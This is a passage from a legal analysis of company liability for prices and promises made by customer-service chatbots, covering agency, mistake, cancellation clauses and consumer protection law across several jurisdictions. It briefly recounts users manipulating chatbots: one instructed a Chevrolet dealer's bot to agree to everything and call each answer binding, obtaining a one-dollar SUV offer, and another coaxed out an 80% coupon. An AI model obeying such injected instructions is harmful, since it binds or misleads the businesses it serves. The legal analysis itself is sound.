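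Article 8 is optional because it divided opinion during the drafting. Some thought existing law could already handle unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it. Many countries already allow a company to undo some contracts for mistake, and the outcome often depends on what the customer knew.

### Tool or agent?

The American Act calls a program that deals with customers an "electronic agent", but its drafters explain that the term means a tool. Whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own. On this view, a chatbot's message is legally the same as a letter the company wrote and sent.

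Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, prefers the law of agency, which governs how one person can make contracts for another. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted, and apparent authority to do what the employer has led customers to believe is permitted, even if it isn't. If a shop puts someone behind the till and privately forbids them to give discounts, a customer who receives an ordinary discount can usually keep it. Hinojosa argues that a company does much the same when it presents a chatbot under its own brand as its official customer service. The customer can't see the chatbot's instructions, so they can't tell which promises are authorised.

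The obvious objection to treating a chatbot as an agent is that a program can't agree to anything or pay anyone. Agents agree to act for someone else, owe that person loyalty, and may have to compensate a customer after claiming authority they lacked. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and the Hangzhou court also refused to treat an AI system as an agent. UNCITRAL had rejected the comparison with a sales agent years earlier because it did not want companies to use agency rules that limit an employer's liability when an agent behaves badly.

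The objection seems right, but accepting it does customers little harm. Hinojosa does not want courts to recognise AI as a legal person, and the useful part of the argument is its focus on what the company led the customer to believe. A court that treats the chatbot as a tool must consider nearly the same question, because a message is an offer only if a reasonable customer would understand it as one.

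The two approaches could still produce different results when a chatbot goes beyond its instructions. With a human employee, the company can argue that nobody in that job would normally have such authority, just as a car park attendant wouldn't normally have authority to sell the cars. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the company would have to argue that a reasonable customer would not have taken the message as a serious offer. In practice, judges would probably consider the same evidence in both cases, including how the company described the chatbot, what it normally did and how generous the promise was.

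### BMW Toronto

The best test case so far never reached a court. Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealer BMW Toronto in 2023. By 2026 it needed expensive repairs, and he asked whether the dealer would buy it back. He then received text messages from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" offering him C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his car loan. The message specified that he would owe nothing and receive no cash.

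Giacomelli countered with C$28,500, according to Hughes, or C$28,000, according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn replied that the amount seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then suggested they "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later a sales consultant called to withdraw the offer, saying that Quinn was a chatbot and that the dealer would pay at most C$20,000. The dealer reinstated the offer of C$27,162.79 after CBC News contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted. All the published accounts draw on CBC's report.

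The dealer's sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that the chatbot was never meant to negotiate, only to pass on offers from staff. An employee had communicated badly, and the chatbot had treated the loan balance as the price the dealer would pay. That restriction would not have helped the dealer much, because Giacomelli had no way of knowing about it. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* reports that he did not even know he was dealing with a machine.

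The first message looks very much like an offer. It went to one person, concerned one car and gave a price to the cent. The car was already at the dealership for repair, so the dealer could inspect it. The editor of a trade magazine also called the message a firm offer in Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). An Ontario statute lets a program and an individual form a contract, so the lack of human review would not have prevented one.

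Giacomelli's difficulty was that he replied with a higher price. Hughes writes that Giacomelli thought he could fall back on the first offer if the dealer refused. In common-law countries, a counteroffer normally rejects the original offer, and the customer can't accept the original afterwards unless the other side renews it. An Alberta court found such a renewal in *Livingstone v. Evans* (1925), where a seller asked C$1,800 for some land, the buyer proposed C$1,600, and the seller replied that he could not reduce the price. The court took this to mean that the C$1,800 offer was still open. Quinn's reply welcomed the higher figure, so it did not renew the first offer. Giacomelli might have argued that he had only asked whether the dealer would go higher, which would not reject the offer, but that argument would depend on his exact words.

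Giacomelli could also have argued that the chatbot accepted his counteroffer. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that a lawyer consulted by CBC thought it reasonable for him to believe he had an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". But the chatbot had also told him that the team still had to consider the figure, which suggests that nobody had accepted it yet. Any contract on this basis would also have been for C$28,500 or C$28,000, not the C$27,162.79 that the dealer eventually paid.

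The Miami Herald reported that Giacomelli accepted the first offer, which would make the dispute much simpler. Most other accounts mention a counteroffer. If they are right, the dealer had a decent argument that it withdrew in time, since under common law a company can generally withdraw an offer until the customer accepts it. German law is stricter and normally binds a company to its offer until the customer's time to reply runs out.

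Whether a contract existed made a difference of thousands of dollars. If the car was worth the C$20,000 that staff were willing to pay, Giacomelli's expectation loss was C$7,162.79 at the first price and C$8,500 at the higher of the two reported counteroffers. A claim for negligent misrepresentation like Moffatt's would have covered only his reliance loss, which was close to zero because the dealer corrected the error within moments and he still had the car.

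No court considered these arguments, so the episode sets no precedent. Edelstein's article reports only that the dealer changed its mind after CBC called, although the headline implies that someone forced it to pay. The reversal is evidence of what bad publicity can achieve. The dealer has since decided that only human employees will present buy-back offers.

### Customers who steer the chatbot

Giacomelli did nothing to produce the wrong figure, but other customers have talked a chatbot into a price and then asked the company to honour it. American courts' well-known test for deals that look too good to be true comes from *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999). Pepsi ran a promotion in which customers collected points for prizes. Its television advertisement ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at school, and a caption gave the jet's price as 7 million Pepsi points. The rules let customers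 buy points for ten cents each. John Leonard sent 15 points and a cheque for about $700,000 and demanded the jet, which cost some $23 million.

The federal court in New York ruled against Leonard on two grounds relevant to chatbot prices. An advertisement is normally not an offer, and no reasonable person would have thought that this one seriously offered a jet. Leonard's own belief and Pepsi's private intention were irrelevant. A personal reply from a chatbot may not count as an advertisement, but the customer would still have to show that a reasonable person would have taken the price as a serious offer.

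In December 2023 a user told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The user then asked for a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer did not sell the car at that price. A dollar can be enough to support a contract, because common-law courts do not usually ask whether a price is fair. But no reasonable person would believe that a dealer seriously meant to sell a new Tahoe for a dollar, and this user had even less reason to believe it, having told the chatbot how to reply. The phrase "legally binding" does not change this, because it expressed the user's intention rather than the dealer's.

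The reported British case is harder. Hinojosa takes it from a Reddit post of February 2026, so the facts are uncertain. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small company's chatbot to create a discount and then raise it to 80%, and the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout did not accept the code, but the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

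Shops sometimes sell off old stock at an 80% discount, so such an offer is not absurd in the way that a one-dollar car is. Bargaining is not dishonest, and a customer who patiently haggles with a human salesperson can keep the price they negotiate. Hinojosa argues that a company should honour its chatbot's promises, but accepts that this customer's behaviour made the case easier for the owner.

The rejected code is probably the owner's best argument. Before the checkout rejected it, the customer could claim to have believed that the chatbot was free to bargain. The rejection gave the customer a reason to doubt the discount, and an honest customer would have asked a person before ordering. The owner could also argue that the order was itself the customer's offer, which the company never accepted. That argument would be weaker if the chatbot's discount was already an offer for those goods,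 or if the company had confirmed the order when it took the deposit.

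## When can a company withdraw a mistaken price?

After a customer has accepted an offer, the company may be able to escape the contract by showing that the price was a mistake. A mistake doesn't normally undo a contract, because customers have to be able to rely on what a company told them. Courts make exceptions for unilateral mistakes, meaning those made by only one side. In England and Singapore, the company's chances depend mainly on whether the customer knew of the error. American courts may also release a company from a very harsh bargain even if the customer didn't know of the error. German law releases companies more readily but can require them to reimburse what the customer spent in reliance on the price.

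Judges developed these rules for typing slips and faulty data transfers. None of the leading cases concerns a language model.

### What the customer knew

In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers offered Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. There are about three pieces in a pound, so the buyer would have paid about a third of the intended price. The two sides had previously negotiated by the piece, as was usual in the trade. The court concluded that the buyer must have known of the mistake and so had no contract to enforce.

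The Singapore Court of Appeal applied the same principle to a website price in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005). In January 2003 an employee of a related company accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 while working on a training template. Nobody at the seller noticed for five days. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, and the seller's system had confirmed the orders automatically. Six buyers sued when the seller refused to deliver. They had ordered 1,606 printers between them, according to the case note *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*. At the list price, those printers were worth about S$6.1 million more than the buyers had agreed to pay.

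All six buyers lost. One had discussed with a friend online whether the price was wrong, ordered 100 printers, and then emailed 54 friends and business associates to say the price might be an error. Others had looked up the usual price, about US$2,000, before ordering in bulk. Some said they had thought the model might be obsolete, but the judges did not believe anyone would plan to resell a hundred obsolete printers at a large profit. One buyer had phoned the seller later that morning to check his order. The court took this as a sign that he had doubted the price all along, and said he should have waited until morning before ordering.

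Under the judgment, a contract is void, meaning that it never existed, if:

1. the company made a mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price; and
2. the customer actually knew of it.

A court can infer from the circumstances that the customer knew the price was a mistake. A customer who had a real reason to suspect an error and deliberately ignored it counts as having known. There is no set threshold for the size of the error, but the size is evidence of what the customer must have realised.

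If the customer did not know about the mistake but should have, a Singapore court can still set the contract aside if the customer also behaved improperly, for instance by keeping quiet about a suspicion. This second rule comes from equity, a more flexible body of law that courts developed alongside the common law. It lets the judge protect third parties, such as someone who has already bought one of the printers from the first buyer. The company's carelessness weakens its claim but does not automatically defeat it. English courts doubt that they have this power, while some Canadian courts use it more freely.

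Neither rule entitles the customer to recover money spent in reliance on the price, although a judge acting in equity can attach conditions to the company's release. Otherwise the customer would need a separate claim, such as negligent misrepresentation. A customer who knew the price was wrong would lose that claim too, because nobody can reasonably rely on a statement they know to be false.

### How harsh the bargain would be

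In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), the Supreme Court of California released a seller even though the buyer had done nothing wrong. A Lexus dealer advertised a used 1995 Jaguar in a newspaper for $25,995. The dealer had meant that price for a 1994 model and wanted $37,995 for the newer car, but the newspaper's staff had changed the price without changing the description. Brian Donovan tried to buy the car at the advertised price. He had seen similar cars elsewhere for $8,000 to $10,000 more, but the trial court found that he was unaware of the mistake.

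The judges first held that the advertisement was an offer, because a state law required car dealers to sell at their advertised prices, and that Donovan had accepted it. They then adopted a rule from section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that section, a company can undo the contract if:

1. it made a mistake about a basic assumption behind the contract;
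2. the mistake has a material effect on the exchange, to the company's disadvantage;
3. the company does not bear the risk of the mistake; and
4. either enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or the customer had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

The dealer's error was 32% of the intended price. It had paid $35,000 for the Jaguar, so it would have lost more than $9,000 on the sale, while Donovan would have gained $12,000. The majority considered enforcing the sale on those terms unconscionable. It found that the dealer had at worst been careless in not checking the final version of the advertisement, and that ordinary carelessness did not make the dealer bear the risk of the mistake.

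The court set no minimum percentage. It cited an earlier case in which a builder was allowed to withdraw a bid about 7% too low, but a 7% error on a construction contract can cost a builder its whole profit. *Donovan* is also weaker authority on unconscionability than it looks. Two of the six judges dissented because the dealer had never asked to have the contract undone and the parties had not argued about unconscionability. The dissent added that the sale would probably have had little economic effect on the dealer.

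The customer's spending matters more under this approach than in Singapore. The dealer had immediately offered to pay for Donovan's fuel, time and effort, and the majority counted his refusal of that offer against him. A court may refuse to undo the contract if the customer has relied on the price and can't return to where they started, but the majority distinguished Donovan's position from that situation. California law also allows a court to release the company on condition that it compensates the customer.

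### How quickly the company corrects itself

On 26 January 2005, the German Federal Court of Justice let a retailer undo the sale of a notebook computer that its website had mispriced (VIII ZR 79/04). An employee had entered €2,650, but the software that copied the price to the website changed it to €245 (Ackermann 2013). The court treated the faulty transfer like a typing slip.

German lawyers call this avoidance. Rüfner, in *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I (25)*, sets out the main steps for a buyer who misspeaks on the telephone. Applied to a company, they require that:

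1. the company said something it did not mean to say, through a slip or a garbled transmission;
2. it would not have said it if it had known the facts and judged them sensibly;
3. it tells the customer that it no longer stands by the contract; and
4. it does so without undue delay once it notices the error.

The contract is then void from the start. The company doesn't have to show that the customer knew of the mistake, that the error was large or that it took care. But section 122 of the Civil Code requires the company to compensate the customer for money spent in reliance on the contract, up to what the contract was worth to them. It owes nothing to a customer who knew or should have known of the mistake.

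German courts give a company little time to withdraw a mistaken price. bevh, an association of German online retailers, advises that courts have allowed at most 14 days, and that in 2004 the higher regional court in Hamm gave one large online retailer only four. The wording of the withdrawal matters less. In a dispute over ten generators priced far too low online, a lower court accepted a message that simply "cancelled" the order because of a "system error". It considered it irrelevant whether someone had mistyped the price or a transfer had failed. The higher regional court in Düsseldorf dismissed the buyer's appeal.

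However, a company cannot avoid a contract over every computer error. Rüfner, in *Einführung in das Zivilrecht I (27)*, describes a builder whose computer left transport and assembly costs out of a bid. The builder could not avoid the contract because it had stated the price it meant to state. The Federal Court of Justice held that this applied even if the customer had noticed the error, although good faith can prevent a customer from exploiting such a mistake in extreme cases.

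A chatbot that quotes €700 when the listed price is €1,000 resembles the notebook software. If the listed price is €700 because someone forgot the cost of shipping, the chatbot has passed on the price the company chose, and the company is in the builder's position. A chatbot that adds up the components of a price incorrectly falls between these cases. Avoidance seems fairer in that case if the company's records show what the correct total would have been, because nobody at the company adopted the wrong one.

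### Four quotes for a €1,000 bicycle

Suppose a shop sells a bicycle for €1,000, roughly what similar models cost elsewhere. Its chatbot quotes a lower price to a customer who has never seen the correct price. The quote counts as a binding offer, and the customer accepts it and spends €60 on a van to collect the bicycle. The next morning, before the customer has collected the bicycle, the shop notices the error and immediately tells them. The table gives the likely outcomes.

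| Quote | Customer's gain at that price | England and Singapore | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €950 | €50 | Binds the shop | Probably binds the shop | Shop can probably withdraw but owes €50 towards the van |
| €700 | €300 | Binds the shop unless the customer knew | Uncertain | Shop can withdraw but owes €60 for the van |
| €200 | €800 | Probably void, if the court infers that the customer knew | Shop can probably withdraw | Shop can withdraw and probably owes nothing |
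| €1 | €999 | Void | Shop can withdraw | Shop can withdraw and owes nothing |

If a €1,000 product is quoted at €950, the customer sees an ordinary discount and has no reason to question it. The €50 loss is also too small to make the sale unconscionable. In Germany the shop could still try to withdraw, but it would gain nothing because it would have to pay the customer €50 in compensation, which is capped at what the contract was worth to the customer.

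The differences are greatest at €700. A 30% reduction is common in a sale, so an English court would probably hold the shop to that price. In California, the error is close to the 32% in *Donovan*, but the loss is €300 rather than $12,000. If the shop had bought the bicycle for €650, it would still cover its purchase price, and a judge might well decide that enforcing the sale was not unconscionable. BMW Toronto's first buy-back offer, about 36% above what its staff were willing to pay, would have raised similar difficulties.

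Clearance prices do go as low as €200, so a customer quoted that price could honestly believe it, and what they did next would matter. Someone who ordered one bicycle to ride is more believable than someone who looked up the usual price and ordered fifty. The €1 quote, like the one-dollar Tahoe, is hardly a serious offer, so a court might not reach the question of mistake.

Small errors tend to bind because a customer can't easily tell a small error from a genuine discount. The chance that an offer is a mistake is the number of mistaken offers at that price divided by the number of all offers at that price. The following counts are invented, but the pattern should hold for most goods. If the market contains 500 genuine offers of a €1,000 bicycle at €950 and 5 mistaken ones, the chance is about 1%. With 2 genuine offers at €200 and 5 mistaken ones, it is 71%. At €1 it is 100%, because nobody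 sells such a bicycle for €1 on purpose. The customer can therefore spot an absurd price with almost no effort, but only the shop can check whether €950 is right.

In the same formula, *e* rises if chatbots misquote prices often enough. A company could then argue that customers should have been suspicious of even ordinary discounts. Courts should resist that argument because it would give a company a better defence the more often its own system was wrong.

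### When no human sees the price

The customer in the bicycle example read the quote and could judge it, but in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, software acted for both sides of the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders there itself. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, and the supply of orders dwindled. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

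That price came from B2C2, another trader. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed his software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when it found too few other orders to calculate a price from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake.

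Four of the five judges rejected this defence. They held that there had been no mistake about the price, because both programs had run exactly as programmed. The two customers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The majority compared them to a company in a 2008 English case that had agreed to settle a claim after getting a date wrong. The other side had noticed and said nothing, but the settlement still stood because the date was not one of its terms.

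The majority added that Quoine would have lost even if there had been a relevant mistake, because B2C2 had not known of it. B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the program and the trade. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit that. They answered no, because he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

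Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance saw no reason to bind people who use computers to a result that anyone would immediately recognise as an error.

If a shop sets a price of €1,000 and its chatbot quotes €700, the case is much closer to the S$66 printer or the €245 notebook than to *Quoine*. In *Quoine*, B2C2's software offered the price its programmer had entered, and the exchange bought at the best price available, as it was programmed to do. The chatbot stated a price the shop had not set. A customer might argue that the language model also worked as built, because it generated probable text, and that the shop was therefore wrong only about its chatbot's accuracy and not about the price, but this takes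 the comparison too far. The customer's argument is better if the shop told the chatbot to bargain down to €700, because the shop had then authorised that price. If the shop left the price entirely to the model, it has no intended price to compare with the quote and may struggle to show any mistake at all.

The majority's test for knowledge works for a human customer, because a court can ask what the customer knew, but it runs into difficulty when the customer also uses an AI system that accepts the quote without showing it to anyone. Nobody wrote a rule telling that system which bicycle prices to accept, so a court looking for knowledge on the programmer's part would almost always find none. The shop would then be bound even at €1, unless the customer had told the system to look for pricing errors or had learned of the mistake before the purchase.

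The majority had good reason to consult Boonen's intentions, because he chose the price of 10 bitcoin himself. Nobody decides in advance what the model's answer will be, even if the model is deterministic. The trial judge in *Quoine* had expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said, in effect, to have "a mind of their own". Mance's question would suit them better, and a court would ask whether a reasonable customer who saw the quote would have recognised the mistake. The optional rule in UNCITRAL's Model Law, which depends on what the customer knew or should have known, would probably lead to a similar result.

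### Does choosing an error-prone system mean accepting the risk?

A company that installs a language model knows that the model will sometimes state wrong figures, and nobody at the company reads each quote before the customer does. The company saves money by not checking, so it seems fair that it should also bear the losses. American law offers some support for this. Under section 154 of the Restatement, a company bears the risk of a mistake if it knew that its knowledge of the relevant facts was limited but treated that knowledge as sufficient. A court can also assign the risk to the company when that is reasonable in the circumstances. Similarly, under German law, people who sign a document without reading it usually can't avoid it for error unless they had a definite but wrong idea of what it contained.

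Every company knows its staff will occasionally mistype a price, so if general awareness of possible errors were enough to rule out a defence of mistake, no company could ever use one. The judges in *Donovan* rejected that rule, pointing out that it would force a dealer who overlooked a misprint to sell a $75,000 car for $75. They also cited a 1951 case in which the court released a builder who had accidentally left out an item, even though the city's bidding form said that bidders would not be released because of errors. The German principle does not help the customer much either, because a shop with a price list has a definite idea of what its chatbot should say.

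The reply works for an isolated error but not for a known and recurring one. The dealer in *Donovan* regularly had its advertisements proofread and warned its staff and customers about misprints it found. The court noted that there was no evidence of "deliberate indifference" to errors. A shop that has seen its chatbot misquote prices fifty times and leaves it running unchanged could not claim the same care. A court would have good reason to make that shop bear the risk, at least for plausible quotes such as €950 or €700. The customer quoted €1 would still lose, however careless the shop had been, because that was never a serious offer.

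This dispute matters less under German law, because a company can usually withdraw even if it was careless, but must pay for an innocent customer's wasted spending whether or not it was at fault. The customer with the van would get back the money spent on the van, but not a bicycle for €700.

### Clauses that let the company cancel

Many companies try to avoid these uncertainties by reserving a right to cancel mispriced orders. Quoine tried this with a risk statement on its website, which warned that the company might cancel a transaction that took effect at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that this clause was not part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded the statement without telling users that it changed their terms. The clause would not have covered these trades anyway, since it concerned system failures that produced a value the user had not intended. The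 judges also refused to read it as a general power to cancel trades that Quoine found unreasonable. Quoine's main terms said that a completed order was "irreversible", which counted against the company.

Quoine's users included professional traders, but consumers have further protection against standard terms, which a company writes in advance for all its customers. Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term may be unfair if it lets the seller end a contract at its discretion but gives the consumer no such right. Section 308 of the German Civil Code invalidates terms that let a company withdraw without an objectively justified reason stated in the contract. Courts apply such rules to everyday retail terms. In *VIII ZR 284/04* (2005), for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice reviewed a term that let a mail-order retailer send a substitute when the ordered item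 was unavailable.

A term that lets a shop cancel any order at any time would therefore probably fail. A term that covers only obvious pricing errors and promises a prompt refund is much more likely to be upheld, but it adds little, because the shop could usually withdraw from a €1 or €200 quote without it. The shop needs a clause that covers the €700 quote, which the customer had no reason to doubt, but that is the clause a court is most likely to strike down.

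A general notice that errors are "reserved" gives a company even less protection. lg2g.info's *Legal Nature of Hints as "Changes and Errors Reserved" and "Pictures Similar"* describes a customer who checked repeatedly that a mobile data tariff included 100 MB, was told each time that it did, and found out after signing that it did not. The provider eventually released the customer, and a consumer federation challenged the notice in court. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that a catalogue notice of this kind was not a contract term, so it could not give the company a right to cancel.

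Companies can also try to delay the contract by stating in their terms that they accept an order only when they dispatch the goods. This doesn't help if their systems accept the order first. The printer seller, whose website confirmed orders within minutes, argued unsuccessfully that no contracts existed and that they were subject to available stock. A chatbot can cause the same problem by telling a customer that the bicycle is theirs for €700. In Germany, individually agreed terms take priority over standard terms, so the customer could argue that the chatbot's message overrides the dispatch clause.

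## What does consumer protection law add?

Contract law can leave a misled customer with nothing, because a price stated by a chatbot may be only information rather than an offer, and a company can undo some contracts it made by mistake. Under consumer protection statutes, liability depends mainly on whether the figure was likely to mislead. The customer often doesn't need a contract to bring a claim, and a regulator usually doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

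These statutes also cover wrong figures that no customer would want to enforce. Suppose a customer wants to return a coat and the shop's chatbot wrongly says the deadline passed yesterday. There is no offer to accept, so the rules on offers don't help. But the answer could lead the customer to keep a coat they were entitled to return, and both EU and UK law forbid false statements likely to have that effect.

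Regulators can also act when no customer has complained or lost money. In many countries consumer associations can do the same, as one did against the beauty clinic in Hamm.

### The European Union

The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets a common test, which each EU country applies through its own law. A company's statement is a misleading practice if:

1. it is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers;
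2. it contains false information, or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, about a listed subject such as the price or the consumer's rights; and
3. it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken.

EU consumer law assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. A false offer of a car for one euro would probably not deceive such a person, but a false 30% discount might. Transactional decisions include more than purchases. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the decision to enter a shop is also a transactional decision.

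A single wrong digit can breach consumer protection law, as the CJEU held in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable customer, Mr Szabó, asked UPC which period his last annual bill covered. UPC mistyped the month and told him the period ran until 10 February 2011 instead of 10 January. Szabó asked to end his contract on 10 February so that he would use exactly what he had paid for. UPC then billed him 5,243 forints (about €20) for the extra weeks, during which he was also paying a new provider. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints (about €90).

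A Budapest court cancelled the fine. It reasoned that one clerical error affecting one customer was not a "practice", that UPC had not meant to mislead anyone, and that Szabó could have found the right date elsewhere. The CJEU disagreed on all three points. Its reasoning would also apply to a chatbot that gives one customer the wrong refund deadline.

Taking care is not a defence either. In *CHS Tour Services GmbH v Team4 Travel GmbH* (2013), a travel agency advertised that certain hotels were available only through it. The hotels had promised the agency exclusivity but broke that promise. The CJEU held that a misleading practice is unfair even if the company met the standard of professional diligence. A deployer therefore can't defeat the claim by showing that it tested its chatbot thoroughly.

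The directive requires each country to let people and organisations with a legitimate interest, including competitors, challenge misleading practices in court or before an authority. The court or authority can order the company to stop, even without proof of loss, intention or negligence.

Customers who want money have a harder task. Since May 2022, EU countries have had to give them individual remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, but each country can set conditions. Germany's Unfair Competition Act awards damages only if the company acted intentionally or negligently, so fault matters again when a customer claims a loss. The Hamm court's alternative reasoning, that a company should expect its chatbot to hallucinate, would help such a customer show negligence.

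When national authorities act together on a cross-border infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown, according to EU Monitor, a website on EU legislation. Each country sets its own limit for national cases.

### The United Kingdom

The UK test, in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, is close to the European one. A company breaks the law if it gives false or misleading information that is relevant to a transactional decision and likely to make the average consumer decide differently.

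The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the main national enforcer, explains the test in *Unfair commercial practices* (2025). A single act counts as a practice, and nobody has to show that it affected a real consumer. Clicking through on a website, visiting a shop and exercising a refund right all count as decisions. A correct price at the checkout therefore doesn't necessarily cure a wrong one in the chat, because the wrong price may already have led the customer to click through to the checkout.

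A stricter rule covers an "invitation to purchase", which is information about a product and its price that lets a consumer decide whether to buy. It must state the total price, including every unavoidable charge. A chatbot that describes a flight and quotes £120 for it probably makes such an invitation. If the chatbot leaves out a compulsory £15 fee, the airline breaks the law even when the omission would not have changed anyone's decision.

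The CMA can itself fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order compensation. Other regulators and local trading standards offices can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Consumers' Association (Which?) can ask a court to stop a practice but not to fine the company. Under the enforcement part of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the practice must harm the collective interests of consumers. A single act can do this, but an enforcer would have to explain how one answer to one person harmed consumers in general.

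Misleading customers can also be a crime, punishable by an unlimited fine in England and Wales and, in serious cases, up to two years in prison. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that the offence resulted from a mistake, an accident, another person's act or some other cause beyond its control, and that it took all reasonable precautions. A company whose chatbot invented a price might meet both conditions if it had tested the system well. This defence does not apply to the CMA's fines.

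Customers' own claims still depend on regulations from 2008, because the government has not yet brought the replacement provisions into force. Business Companion's *Protection from unfair trading (consumers' rights of redress)*, from the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, describes three remedies for a customer whose decision to buy owed much to a misleading statement:

- The customer can undo the purchase within 90 days and get a full refund, as long as there is still something to return.
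- The customer can instead claim a discount. For purchases under £5,000 it ranges from 25% if the breach is more than minor to 100% if it is very serious.
- The customer can claim damages for further losses, unless the company shows that the breach was a mistake or outside its control and that it took all reasonable precautions.

These remedies apply only if the statement helped bring about a contract or a payment. The customer who kept the coat because of a false deadline had already bought it when the chatbot gave the deadline. The shop may have broken the law, but the customer has no claim under these regulations and would have to try negligent misrepresentation instead.

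### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) apply these terms to AI in *Algorithmic UDAP*, a paper mainly about discrimination in lending ("UDAP" is the usual abbreviation for unfair and deceptive acts or practices). A practice is deceptive if:

1. it misleads a consumer or is likely to;
2. the consumer's interpretation is reasonable in the circumstances; and
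3. the statement is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does.

Gillis and colleagues conclude that some hallucinations plausibly meet this definition. A wrong price is among the easiest cases because few facts matter more to a buyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove the company intended to deceive anyone.

A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A company could argue that the benefits of quick answers outweigh the harm from occasional errors. In their analysis of lending models, Gillis and colleagues would count only benefits that are strictly necessary for the company's business aim. If a court took the same approach to a shop's chatbot, it would weigh the harm against what customers gain from leaving the prices unchecked, which is much less than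 they gain from having the chatbot.

Providers of consumer financial products must also avoid abusive practices. These include materially interfering with a customer's understanding of the terms and taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on the provider. Gillis and colleagues suggest that a mortgage company's chatbot could do this by misstating repayment terms, and a tax program could do it by inventing deductions. They cite no ruling that applied the ban on abusive practices to a chatbot.

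The point about reliance seems overstated for an ordinary error. If a lender's chatbot accidentally understates a repayment and the lender gains nothing from it, the lender has hardly taken advantage of the borrower. The borrower would do better to argue that the chatbot interfered with their understanding of the loan. The reliance argument is more convincing if the lender knows about the error, profits from it and leaves the chatbot running.

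Customers can't sue under section 5. The FTC can order a company to stop, but generally can't fine it for a first breach of section 5 alone. It can seek fines of up to $53,088 per violation, at the 2025 rate, mainly if the company breaks an earlier order or a specific FTC rule. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency has had to use a slower procedure to get refunds for customers. An early FTC case about AI, against the legal-services company DoNotPay, concerned the company's claims about what its "robot lawyer" could do rather than a wrong answer to a customer.

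State law is therefore more useful to most customers. Every state has a statute against deceptive practices, and according to Gillis and colleagues, all of them let consumers sue. Many states let the customer recover lawyers' fees and a minimum sum or a multiple of the loss, which can make a small claim worth bringing. State attorneys general can also seek civil penalties. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a thousand wrong quotes could in principle cost a company $2.5 million.

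The protection varies widely by state. Gillis and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which 7 states exempted most lenders, 14 exempted utilities and 21 exempted insurers. Two states made customers who lost their lawsuits pay the company's lawyers. Mississippi had added so many restrictions that one scholar considered the consumer's right to sue effectively gone.

New York courts also exclude private disputes that affect only the two parties. In *Oswego Laborers' Local 214 Pension Fund v. Marine Midland Bank* (1995), the state's highest court required conduct with a broader effect on consumers. The court thought the bank's failure to mention a limit on interest could qualify, because the bank had treated the fund like any other customer. A company's chatbot should usually qualify too, because the same system answers everyone, even if it gave the wrong price only once.

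The federal government's efforts to limit state AI rules should have little effect on these claims. A presidential order of December 2025 asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs. In a comment on the agency's draft, the American Civil Liberties Union objects that the draft would penalise companies for trying to comply with state laws against discrimination (ACLU, 2026). A customer who sues over a wrong price relies on a general ban on deception, and a wrong price is not a truthful output. The Utah and California statutes that stop companies from blaming their AI are more vulnerable because they specifically address AI, but losing them would probably change little.

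### Australia

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law has the shortest test of the four. A company breaks it if:

1. it engages in conduct in trade or commerce; and
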